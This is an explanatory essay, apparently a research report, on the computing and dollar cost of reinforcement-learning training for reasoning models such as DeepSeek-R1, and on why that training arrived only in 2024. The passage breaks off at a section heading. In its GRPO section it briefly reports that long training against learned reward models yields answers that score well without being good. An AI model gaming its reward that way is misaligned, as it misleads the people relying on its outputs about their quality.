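# What reasoning reinforcement learning cost, and whether the AI budgets of 2020 to 2023 could have paid for it

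## The two stages of training and how their computing is counted

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. The best-known early examples are OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Developers train these models in two stages. Pretraining produces a general language model from a huge collection of text, and reinforcement learning (RL) then trains that model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Large-scale pretraining was already several years old when the RL stage appeared in public with o1.

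### Pretraining

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. At each position in the text, it uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to each possible next token. The training software compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Training on billions or trillions of tokens produces a base model. It can continue almost any text, including a half-finished maths solution, but pretraining has not rewarded it for reaching the right answer.

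Many developers now put a shorter stage, called mid-training, between pretraining and RL. The model usually still learns to predict the next token, but from a narrower set of better or more relevant text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes mid-training as a bridge between the other two stages. Its computing is counted in the same way as that of pretraining.

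That rule counts FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives it as follows. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. This is the forward pass. Working out how to shift each parameter, the backward pass, takes about twice as much arithmetic, so 4 FLOP more. Altogether:

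FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In a small experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic maths problems, which comes to 6 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁰, or 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a small part of its weights, so the rule should count only those active parameters. The rule also leaves out the arithmetic for attention, the mechanism by which the model compares each token with the ones before it. That arithmetic grows with the length of the text, but omitting it matters little in pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, still uses the factor of 6 and puts the missing attention at about 2% of the total. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and Reflection pretrained it on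 23.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half a million times the small case.

### One step of the RL stage

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the RL stage as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. The software draws a batch of problems, and for each one the model writes a group of complete answers, known as rollouts, which differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A checker scores the rollouts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely. The adjusted model then writes the rollouts for the next batch. Pretraining uses text that exists before training starts, but in RL the model has to keep producing its own training data, because each update leaves the old rollouts slightly out of date.

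*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the group-based version of this loop, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It sampled 64 answers to each question and scored them with a learned reward model, a neural network that estimates how good an answer is. For reasoning problems, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 32 questions per step, with 16 answers to each, and switched to verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check. A maths answer gets 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, while code has to pass a set of test cases. DeepSeek gave up learned reward models here because long training tends to produce answers that score well without being good. Verifiable rewards suit a narrower range of problems, and the company left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

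The score alone doesn't decide how strongly a rollout counts. What matters is how it did against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 rollouts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. If only one rollout in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect on the update. The method is crude because every token in a rollout gets the same credit, including the mistaken steps in an answer that came out right by luck.

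If all 16 rollouts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate, because it uses its full share of computing and the model learns nothing from it. So the base model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before RL of this kind can improve it on that problem, and a bigger budget helps only if the extra attempts include a success.

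GRPO usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, an earlier copy with its weights held fixed, to keep the model from changing too much too quickly. Computing the penalty requires running the reference model over every rollout. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a separate value model, typically about as large as the main one, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* replaces that prediction with the group average. By the counting rule above, training a value model of equal size would add at least another 6 FLOP per parameter for every token.

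### The FLOP of the RL stage

For a dense model the count follows from the same forward and backward passes. Writing a token takes one forward pass, 2 FLOP per parameter. Learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, 6 more. The trainer has to repeat the forward pass because the backward pass needs intermediate results that generation software normally throws away. Zhang and colleagues arrive at this total, plus 2 if a reference model also runs:

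FLOP ≈ 8 × active parameters × rollout tokens (10 × with a reference model)

The number of rollout tokens is the number of steps, times problems per step, times rollouts per problem, times average length. In one of their runs, Zhang and colleagues trained the 100-million-parameter model for 100 steps, with 1,024 problems per step, 6 rollouts per problem, and a limit of 2,048 tokens for each problem and its answer together. That makes at most 1.26 billion tokens. With a reference model, this training would take at most 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a fifth of what pretraining took.

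The research group Epoch AI also uses a factor of 8 in its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, but derives it differently. DeepSeek's base model uses a form of attention that requires unusually many arithmetic operations, which roughly doubles the computing needed for generation, from 2 to 4, when rollouts are around 4,000 tokens long. Epoch AI then adds only the 4 for the backward pass. The two totals match by coincidence, and neither can be safely applied to rollouts of tens of thousands of tokens, where attention takes a growing share of the arithmetic in any model of this type.

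### From FLOP to GPU-hours

Nobody rents FLOP. Companies rent chips by the hour, and the unit is the GPU-hour, one chip in use for one hour. The conversion is:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The peak depends on the chip. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 312 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's A100 and 989 trillion for its successor, the H100, so an H100-hour equals up to about three A100-hours. Utilisation is the share of that peak a run achieves, and even good engineers get nowhere near 100%. Beam's pretraining ran at 21%. The same report gives 13.7% for mid-training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000, though some of that drop is probably because Reflection doesn't count the computing used for attention, and long texts need a lot of it.

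Utilisation is lowest during generation. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using PaLM, Google's model of 540 billion parameters. The model can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, and Pope and colleagues reached 76% utilisation on this step. But it has to generate an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory, along with a cache of stored results for all the earlier tokens, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle during the fetch. Generating many answers in parallel helps, because the weights can be fetched once for all of them, but each answer still needs its own cache. For a model of PaLM's size with standard attention, 512 answers of 2,048 tokens each need a total cache of 3 terabytes, three times the size of the weights, and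 reasoning rollouts can be far longer than 2,048 tokens.

*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured one model's utilisation of a single H100 at 0.1% with basic software and 10% once the software handled many requests together. These were audio models, so the figures show only the rough order of magnitude. An ordinary monitoring dashboard does not reveal such low utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that a chip waiting on memory can still register as busy.

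Uneven answer lengths waste more time, because in the simplest set-up the update can't begin until the last rollout is finished. *RollPacker* (2025) found that three quarters of answers in its test runs were shorter than about 1,100 tokens while the longest reached 16,000, so most chips finished early and sat idle. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on 64 GPUs in which the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

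Generation therefore takes most of the time, although it is only a quarter of the arithmetic by the 2 + 6 count. *RollPacker* puts it at about 70% of each step. He and colleagues measured 84% for code and 91% for maths when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. Both papers present a faster system, which is some reason to emphasise how slow the baseline is. Gholipour and colleagues measured only 49% on shorter answers of the kind a commercial service produces, and 58% on a variant of the same workload with long reasoning. Developers can also let generation and updating overlap, but the model then learns from slightly outdated rollouts. In all these measurements, generation's share of the time is larger than its share of the arithmetic, and longer reasoning increases it further.

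The small case shows how much this matters, assuming A100s run at 40% utilisation for pretraining and the learning part of RL, and at 5% for generation. These are round numbers for illustration.

| | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 13.4 |
| RL stage: generating rollouts | 0.25 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 |
| RL stage: reference model and learning | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 |

The RL stage uses a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining but half as many GPU-hours. If utilisation during generation were 1%, the RL stage would take almost 25 GPU-hours, more than pretraining, even though its FLOP count would be unchanged. A developer's published GPU-hours are therefore much better evidence of cost than an outsider's FLOP estimate, which can't be converted into money without guessing the utilisation.

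Chips also cost money while a crashed run is down. Beam's pretraining occupied 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours, and 77% of that time went to training steps that Reflection kept. The rest went to restarts, lost progress and other uses of the cluster.

### From GPU-hours to dollars

The last step converts GPU-hours to dollars by multiplying them by a rental price, which is nearly always an assumption. Epoch AI used $2 an hour for the H800, a chip in the same family as the H100, to price DeepSeek's training. At $1 or $4 an hour, the estimate would halve or double for the same amount of computing. A company that owns its chips pays no hourly rent, so its dollar figure is only what the same hours would have cost on the market. Rental prices also vary by year and by chip. It is therefore safest to compare a 2025 run with a 2020 budget in FLOP, then in GPU-hours on a named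 chip, and in dollars only if the rental price is stated.

Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 cost about $1 million. The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low, and it assumes about the same utilisation as in pretraining. That is a fraction of what it cost to pretrain the same base model, and a company that could pretrain GPT-3 in 2020 could easily have afforded it. This raises the question of whether cost or something else delayed the RL stage until 2024.

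## Four explanations of why reasoning training came late

By 2022 researchers had most of the parts of a reasoning model. They knew a language model solves more hard problems when the prompt tells it to think step by step. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects what human raters prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* cites 2022 papers on both methods. Replacing the raters with an answer key seems like a small change, but the first models trained successfully this way were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training.

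There are at least four possible reasons for the delay. Labs may have lacked the recipe, or been unable to afford a good enough base model. They may have trained their base models on the wrong text. Or the search for the recipe may have cost far more than the final run. Few people have argued about the timing directly. Most of the relevant remarks come from people who were pricing a model or forecasting growth, and several of these remarks support more than one explanation.

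### The recipe was missing

The main premise comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025, the week after DeepSeek released R1. In his account, companies usually make progress by spending more on the same kind of training or finding ways to make it cheaper, and occasionally they start to scale up something new. From 2020 to 2023 they mostly scaled up pretraining, and in 2024 they turned to RL on written-out reasoning. Because they had barely started, they were all still spending little on it, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". If that is right, labs could have afforded this stage earlier, since they were already paying far more for pretraining, and they skipped it because they didn't know how to make it work.

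Amodei doesn't draw that conclusion. He was defending US export controls on chips, and he argued that a cheap R1 did not weaken the case for them because companies would soon be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the RL stage. Epoch AI also questions his figures in a 2025 article on how far reasoning training can scale. They may be hypothetical, and Amodei could presumably only guess what other companies spent. But *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, also describes labs' spending on RL as generally small despite the large gains.

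The gains were large enough to make the delay puzzling. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores within a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It uses the curve to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's non-reasoning counterpart, would have needed to match o1's scores. On three tests of science and maths, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. A lab that knew in 2021 that such a gain was possible would surely have pursued it, although a gain measured on GPT-4o may not carry over to a weaker model.

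The idea was not new, so if something was missing, it was in the details of the method. Lambert says that learning from whether an answer is correct is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. He lists two early attempts on language models, STaR and TRICE, which used known answers to train step-by-step reasoning in 2022 and 2023. He says the early methods either did not scale as far as R1's or made the model worse at other things.

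A single setting can make a large difference to the results of this kind of training. DeepSeek compared its method, GRPO, with the older PPO on competition maths problems, using a small model. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much a token's credit depends on the final result and how much on the value model's forecasts along the way. With λ at 0.95, the default in most public PPO software, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but at 1.0 it came close.

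The arithmetic suggests why. When the only reward comes at the end, its direct weight on a token shrinks by a factor of λ for every token in between:

direct weight of the final reward = λ^(tokens remaining)

At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places from the end gets 0.6% of the direct signal, and a token 1,000 places from the end gets practically none. The rest of the signal for these tokens has to come from the value model's forecasts. DeepSeek considers these forecasts inherently hard to learn for long reasoning, because the reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

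DeepSeek points to a second problem. PPO usually penalizes the model at every token for drifting from the reference model, and the total penalty can grow with the length of the answer, which may discourage long reasoning. DeepSeek moved the penalty to a different part of the calculation and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so that the model could move a long way from its starting point. In 2022, a team that added an answer checker to its RLHF software and kept the default settings could easily have got a poor result and dropped a good idea, though whether any team did so is a guess.

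TechCrunch's *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI ‘reasoning’ models could’ve arrived* (2025) reports that Brown, who worked on o1, thinks certain kinds of reasoning AI could have come 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach. He was talking about programs that play games, his earlier field, so although his view resembles the missing-recipe explanation, it isn't direct evidence for it.

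Brown's interview in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* is more useful because it describes what happened with language models. In late 2021 he expected finding a general method of reasoning to take a long time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it might not be that hard. Progress was gradual, and Brown became convinced only around October or November 2023. Even then his colleagues disagreed about how much it mattered. One, who thought OpenAI was making too much of it, left for a competitor before o1 launched, then changed their mind after seeing how their new colleagues reacted. This is one insider's recollection, but it is good evidence that the method was hard to recognise even for people who had the results in front of them.

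If the recipe was the bottleneck, other companies should have been able to copy it quickly and cheaply once they knew it worked. This happened with R1, which came out about four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1. Today's recipe should also turn a base model from 2020 to 2023 into a reasoning model, but R1 doesn't test that because DeepSeek started from a base model from late 2024.

### The base model needed more computing

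Ege Erdil, who wrote Epoch AI's estimate of R1's cost, considers a good, cheap and fast base model to be "most of the difficulty" in making the RL stage work. He was explaining how DeepSeek could build R1 for so little and doesn't discuss why nobody had done it in 2021, but his reasoning applies to the earlier years too. If the base model is the expensive part, the low price of the RL stage is a poor guide to what a lab would have needed in total.

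The weaker the base model, the more groups of answers are entirely wrong and so teach it nothing. With 16 answers per problem, and a chance p that any one of them is right:

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

DeepSeek's base model started at 15.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. At that rate, about 93% of groups contain at least one right answer. At a success rate of 1%, the share falls to 15%, and at 0.1% it falls to 1.6%, so the lab would pay for about 60 groups to get one the model could learn from. Real problems vary in difficulty, and a lab with a weak model could begin with easier ones, but a poor base model can still make a cheap RL stage expensive.

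Erdil's other two adjectives matter because the model has to write all those answers. DeepSeek's base model, V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A dense model of the same size would need about 18 times as much computing to write the same answers.

Amodei agrees with much of this. He writes that several companies can now make reasoning models if they start from a strong pretrained model, so his essay supports the base-model explanation about as well as the missing-recipe explanation. Brown thinks the method could have come earlier, but that it would have achieved almost nothing on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which he compares to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. The hosts of Latent Space go further and suggest that nobody could have gone from GPT-3 to o1 without GPT-4 and GPT-4o in between, though they call this an untested hypothesis. Lambert reports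 that several sources put the first suitable models at around 2024. There is wide agreement that a base model has to reach some minimum level, but much less evidence on where that level lies. Even if GPT-2 was too weak, the best models of 2022 may have been strong enough.

Amodei's essay also allows a rough estimate of what a base model as good as V3 would have cost earlier. He estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls by about a factor of four a year. At that rate, pretraining a model as good as V3, which cost about $5 million, would have cost 16 times as much in late 2022 and 256 times as much, or more than $1 billion, in late 2020. A 2020 paper by his team had found a much slower rate, a factor of 1.68 a year, from better algorithms alone. Over four years that gives a factor of only 8, or about $40 million. The faster rate is Amodei's guess for the mid-2020s, so it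 may be too high for earlier years, while the slower one leaves out cheaper hardware. The range is too wide to show whether a lab could have afforded such a model in 2020.

If computing for the base model was the bottleneck, reasoning training should start to work soon after base models pass the threshold, no matter who tries it. Brown's dates fit this explanation, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and he was convinced seven or eight months later. But the dates also fit a slow search for the recipe, because OpenAI had been experimenting for longer by then. Brown rejects the idea that smarter base models fully explain the timing.

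### The base model needed different text and techniques

The amount of computing used to pretrain a base model is an imperfect measure of its quality. Erdil points out that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to pretrain as V3 but does significantly worse on standard tests. He attributes the difference to V3's better architecture and suspects that its data were better too. A lab in 2021 might therefore have had enough computing and still produced a base model that was no use for RL.

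DeepSeek says V3 was pretrained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with a substantial amount of maths and code, and concludes that the model saw a large volume of worked reasoning. DeepSeek thinks this exposure lets the model produce plausible attempts at a solution, and that RL then picks out and strengthens the good ones.

Some of that text was not available earlier. DeepSeek noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it says it did not add any on purpose. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so web pages collected in 2020 would have contained very few such answers. A lab could have looked for substitutes, such as textbooks or solutions written by paid experts, but it would have needed to know they were worth having.

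Technique could also help explain the delay. Lambert calls the ability to handle long texts a prerequisite for advanced reasoning, since solving a hard problem can take thousands of tokens. DeepSeek's results with R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by RL alone, support this. DeepSeek first capped the model's answers at 32,768 tokens. When it doubled the cap late in training, answer length and scores both jumped. A base model that can only handle a few thousand tokens cannot produce answers that long.

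This explanation is pieced together more than the other three. DeepSeek's remark about reasoning in the pretraining text comes from an appendix describing V3, and DeepSeek offers no comparison with a model trained without such text. In its conclusion, DeepSeek says the pretrained model already had the potential to reason. It believes that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing for RL unlocked that potential. This list doesn't explain why other labs were late.

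If text and technique were the bottleneck, two base models pretrained with equal compute should respond very differently to the same RL. A short extra round of training on maths and worked solutions should also make an old model respond better to RL. That would cost much less than pretraining a bigger model, so a lab at the time could have afforded it if it had known what was wrong.

### The search cost more than the final run

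Epoch AI's article on scaling warns that developing a reasoning model might take far more computing than the main training run. A lab may have to run many experiments in parallel to find which problems, rewards and other techniques work. Nobody outside the labs knows how many, because even relatively open developers have published nothing on their research costs. Erdil's estimate for R1 explicitly leaves out experiments and staff. If a lab needed 20 failed runs at $1 million each before one succeeded, it would have spent $21 million, but the published figure would include only the $1 million for the successful run.

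Epoch AI raised this as a possible limit on future growth, and expects the gap between research costs and the cost of the final run to shrink somewhat as the field matures. The gap could have been widest in the years before o1. Amodei says DeepSeek and its American competitors own many more chips than they use to train their headline models. He says they use the rest to develop ideas and to work on larger models that are not ready or needed more than one attempt. He doesn't say how much of this went to reasoning.

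Brown, speaking from inside OpenAI, says the lab had less computing in 2023 than it did later. Any computing it gave to reasoning had to be taken from other work, which made the decision controversial. The hosts mention an unconfirmed rumour of an OpenAI project on reasoning in 2021. Brown doesn't confirm the project, but he says that Sutskever and others were already working on RL around that time, had some success, and built things that later work relied on. He adds that experiments become easier as models get more capable and faster. So a weak base model slows down the experiments and also makes the final run less productive.

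This explanation overlaps with the missing recipe, but the two differ on how much a lab had to spend to find that recipe. If labs mainly lacked the insight, a small team with the right idea could have succeeded early on modest funds. If the main obstacle was the expense of the search, the first lab to succeed should have spent many times the cost of its final run, and later labs should have spent much less because they knew what to aim for.

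### Where the explanations disagree

More than one of these explanations can be true. Lambert's slides for *Lecture 5* of the RLHF Book give three reasons why RL works now: training is easier to keep stable, base models are good enough, and maths and code give clear rewards. But the explanations differ on four points that evidence can address.

| | Recipe missing | Base model short of computing | Wrong text and technique | Costly search |
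|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the RL stage | low | low on a strong base model, high on a weak one | low on a suitable base model | low for the final run |
| Share of a 2020–2023 budget | small | small for RL, but a good base model was out of reach | small, even with extra pretraining | large once experiments count |
| Cost of finding the recipe | modest | not decisive | modest | many times the final run |
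| Could base models of the time have learned? | yes | no, except perhaps the largest | only after training on better text | probably |

All four explanations are consistent with a low cost for the RL stage on a 2024 base model, so R1's training cost alone can't decide between them. A high cost would make the simplest explanation plausible again, that labs couldn't afford the training. The share of a 2020 to 2023 budget that the training would have taken is harder to estimate than it seems, because the same training on an older model and older chips would have cost a different amount. The cost of the search will probably remain the most uncertain of the four as long as labs keep their research spending private.

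Whether the old base models could have learned to reason is the easiest question to test, because the weights of some are public and researchers can apply today's recipe to them. If a model from 2022 learns to reason well, neither a shortage of computing for base models nor the wrong pretraining text can explain the delay. If it fails, researchers can try a small amount of extra pretraining on maths. Success after that would suggest that the text was the problem, and failure would make a shortage of computing more likely.

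## What the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 cost

Epoch AI's figure of $1 million for the RL stage of R1 was an outside estimate. Eight months later, in September 2025, DeepSeek published its own figure of $294,000 in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, published in *Nature*.

### DeepSeek's own figures

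DeepSeek did the training in two rounds. The first produced R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone. This round took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English.

For the second round, DeepSeek collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators and another model rewrote them in a more natural style. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand of these solutions, training it to predict each next token of the text. After an RL stage, the resulting model wrote about 600,000 more reasoning examples, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model again on these and 200,000 examples of other kinds. A last RL stage of 1,700 steps produced R1. The second round took roughly 80 hours on the same 512 chips.

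| | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

These numbers are consistent, since 512 chips running for 198 hours use 101,376 GPU-hours, and 512 chips running for 80 hours use 40,960. But the supplement also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", and four full days would add about $16,000.

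RL probably took nearly all of the 41,000 GPU-hours, though DeepSeek doesn't break the figure down any further. The fine-tuning data came to about 4.3 billion tokens, and three passes over them would take about 2,300 GPU-hours at the efficiency of DeepSeek's pretraining. At R1-Zero's average pace, the last 1,700 steps of RL would take about 32 of the 80 hours.

R1's cost should include R1-Zero, which supplied R1's first examples. But for mathematical reasoning alone, R1-Zero's $202,000 is arguably the better figure. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the first round raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a school competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and R1 finished at 79.8%. The other $92,000 mostly bought a more useful product. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. The second round also improved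 the model's coding, and its rating on competition problems rose from 1,444 to 2,029.

### The cost of the base model

Both rounds started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its pretraining at 2,664,000 H800 GPU-hours, or just under two months on 2,048 chips. At the same $2 an hour, that cost $5.33 million. Training the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens took another 119,000 hours, or $238,000. Including R1's $294,000, the training runs that led to R1 cost about $5.9 million.

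The FLOP count follows from the rule for pretraining:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI rounds this to 3 × 10²⁴. It also calculates a utilisation of 23%, assuming that each chip could do at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is the peak for 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that DeepSeek used for much of V3's arithmetic.

Many people doubted that V3 could have been so cheap. Epoch AI's Erdil thinks the reported hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design, because 23% utilisation is not impressive. Separately, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general cost formulas to V3 and predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It predicts a cost of only $2.9 million because it uses a lower price per hour.

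The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The higher estimates, if accurate, must include costs beyond the final training run, such as buying the chips or years of research. At $2 per GPU-hour, $300 million would buy 150 million GPU-hours, and spreading V3's training computation over that many hours would mean a utilisation of about 0.4%.

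R1-Zero took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, and the whole of R1 took 5.5%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) rounds R1-Zero's total to 100,000 GPU-hours and reports it as 3.75% of pretraining compute. "Compute" here means GPU-hours rather than FLOP, and for this run the two shares differ by about a factor of ten.

### What the $294,000 leaves out

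The biggest omission from the $294,000 figure is the base model, on which DeepSeek spent roughly another $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Headlines that gave only the smaller number made R1 look about twenty times cheaper than it was.

The table also has no line for experiments, including those DeepSeek ran beforehand on A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. It omits wages, the cost of the annotators who rewrote and checked examples, and the training of the two reward models that scored helpfulness and safety in the last 400 steps, although this training was probably cheap. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the $2 an hour is an assumed rental price.

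The table may also omit the hours spent on an earlier R1 model. DeepSeek used the chat version of V3 to tidy up R1-Zero's solutions and to judge some of the later ones. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, that chat version had learned some of its reasoning from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models", so DeepSeek already had some kind of R1 by December 2024, when V3 came out. The table includes that model's hours if it was R1-Zero or an early version of it, but not if it was a separate model.

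### The estimate of January 2025

When Erdil made his estimate, DeepSeek had released R1 but had not published its cost or some of its training settings. He estimated the number of rollout tokens by multiplying four quantities. He read two of them off graphs in the R1 paper, which showed about 8,000 steps and an average of about 4,000 tokens per rollout over the run. He took the other two, 1,024 questions per step and 64 rollouts per question, from his understanding of DeepSeek's earlier work.

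8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

2.1 trillion × 37 billion active parameters × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The factor of 8 already allows for the extra compute that V3's attention mechanism needs. Erdil estimates the total at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of what pretraining took. He assumes that the RL stage used its chips as efficiently as pretraining did. A fifth of V3's GPU-hours is a little over 500,000, which comes to about $1 million at $2 an hour. He considered doubling this to cover R1's second round, but kept to $1 million because he wasn't sure of the batch size.

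Erdil checked the result against time and price. The steps have to run one after another, so 8,000 steps of 4,000 tokens make a chain of 32 million tokens. DeepSeek was serving R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second, and at that speed the chain takes seven to eight days, which seemed reasonable. For the price, he used DeepSeek's charge for V3 output, which was $1.10 per million tokens, or $0.30 with the discount then in effect. Two trillion tokens would cost $2.2 million at the full price and $600,000 at the discount. Both checks seemed to support an estimate of around $1 million. They also persuaded him that utilisation could not have been very low. The RL stage would have cost as much as pretraining only if utilisation had been around 5%, which he considered unrealistic.

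### The same sum with the published settings

In Nature, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report most of the numbers Erdil was missing. They trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. That makes 512 rollouts per step, where Erdil had assumed 65,536.

The recalculation that follows is neither DeepSeek's nor Erdil's. It puts the published settings into his formula and assumes that the rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens:

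10,400 × 512 × 8,000 ≈ 43 billion tokens

43 billion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

| | Erdil's inputs | Published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Rollouts per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Average tokens per rollout | 4,000 | 8,000 (assumed) |
| Rollout tokens | 2.1 trillion | 43 billion |
| FLOP | 6.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Share of pretraining FLOP | about 20% | about 0.4% |

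The new total is about fifty times smaller. The batch size cuts it by a factor of 128, while the extra steps and longer rollouts raise it by a factor of 2.6. Erdil had called the batch size his biggest source of uncertainty, but the only alternative he discussed was 512 questions per step, which would have halved the result.

Erdil's estimate may be so far off because he multiplied by 64 once too often. DeepSeek's batch size of 512 for R1-Zero counts rollouts, not questions. If the 1,024 in its earlier work also counted rollouts, it already included the factor of 64. Without the extra multiplication, he would have arrived at about 1 × 10²² FLOP, very close to the recalculated figure. This explanation is a guess, but it fits well.

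The average length is the weak point of the recalculation, because DeepSeek has published it only as a curve. Eight thousand tokens is probably somewhat high. Erdil read an average of about 4,000 for roughly the first 8,000 steps, before DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. An average of 8,000 for the whole run would require the last 2,200 steps to average about 23,000. An average of 5,000 would require only about 8,700 in those steps, while 12,000 would require about 42,000, which is hard to believe when the limit was 65,536.

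Other evidence on length is indirect. ARC Prize, which tests models on visual puzzles, found that the finished R1-Zero averaged 11,000 tokens per puzzle. The examples that DeepSeek later used to fine-tune R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens for maths and 7,400 for code, but an earlier version of R1 wrote most of these, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers. An average of 5,000 to 8,000 tokens seems most likely.

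| Average length | Rollout tokens | FLOP | Share of pretraining FLOP | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 27 billion | 0.8 × 10²² | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 8,000 | 43 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 12,000 | 64 billion | 1.9 × 10²² | 0.6% | 5.3% |

If every rollout had run to its length limit, R1-Zero would have generated 211 billion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's 2.1 trillion. The older estimate is therefore too high whatever rollout length one assumes.

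The factor of 8 is also uncertain and probably too low, because it leaves out the forward passes of the trainer and the reference model, which add 2 each. With a factor of 12, rollouts of 8,000 tokens take 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of pretraining compute. With rollouts of 12,000 tokens, the share is still below 1%.

Guo and colleagues describe the 10,400 steps as 1.6 passes through the training questions. At 32 questions per step, this implies about 208,000 different questions, but the supplement lists only about 80,000 for reasoning. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the one listed. The discrepancy doesn't affect the recalculation, because the number of rollouts depends only on the steps and the batch size.

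### Why the chips did so little arithmetic

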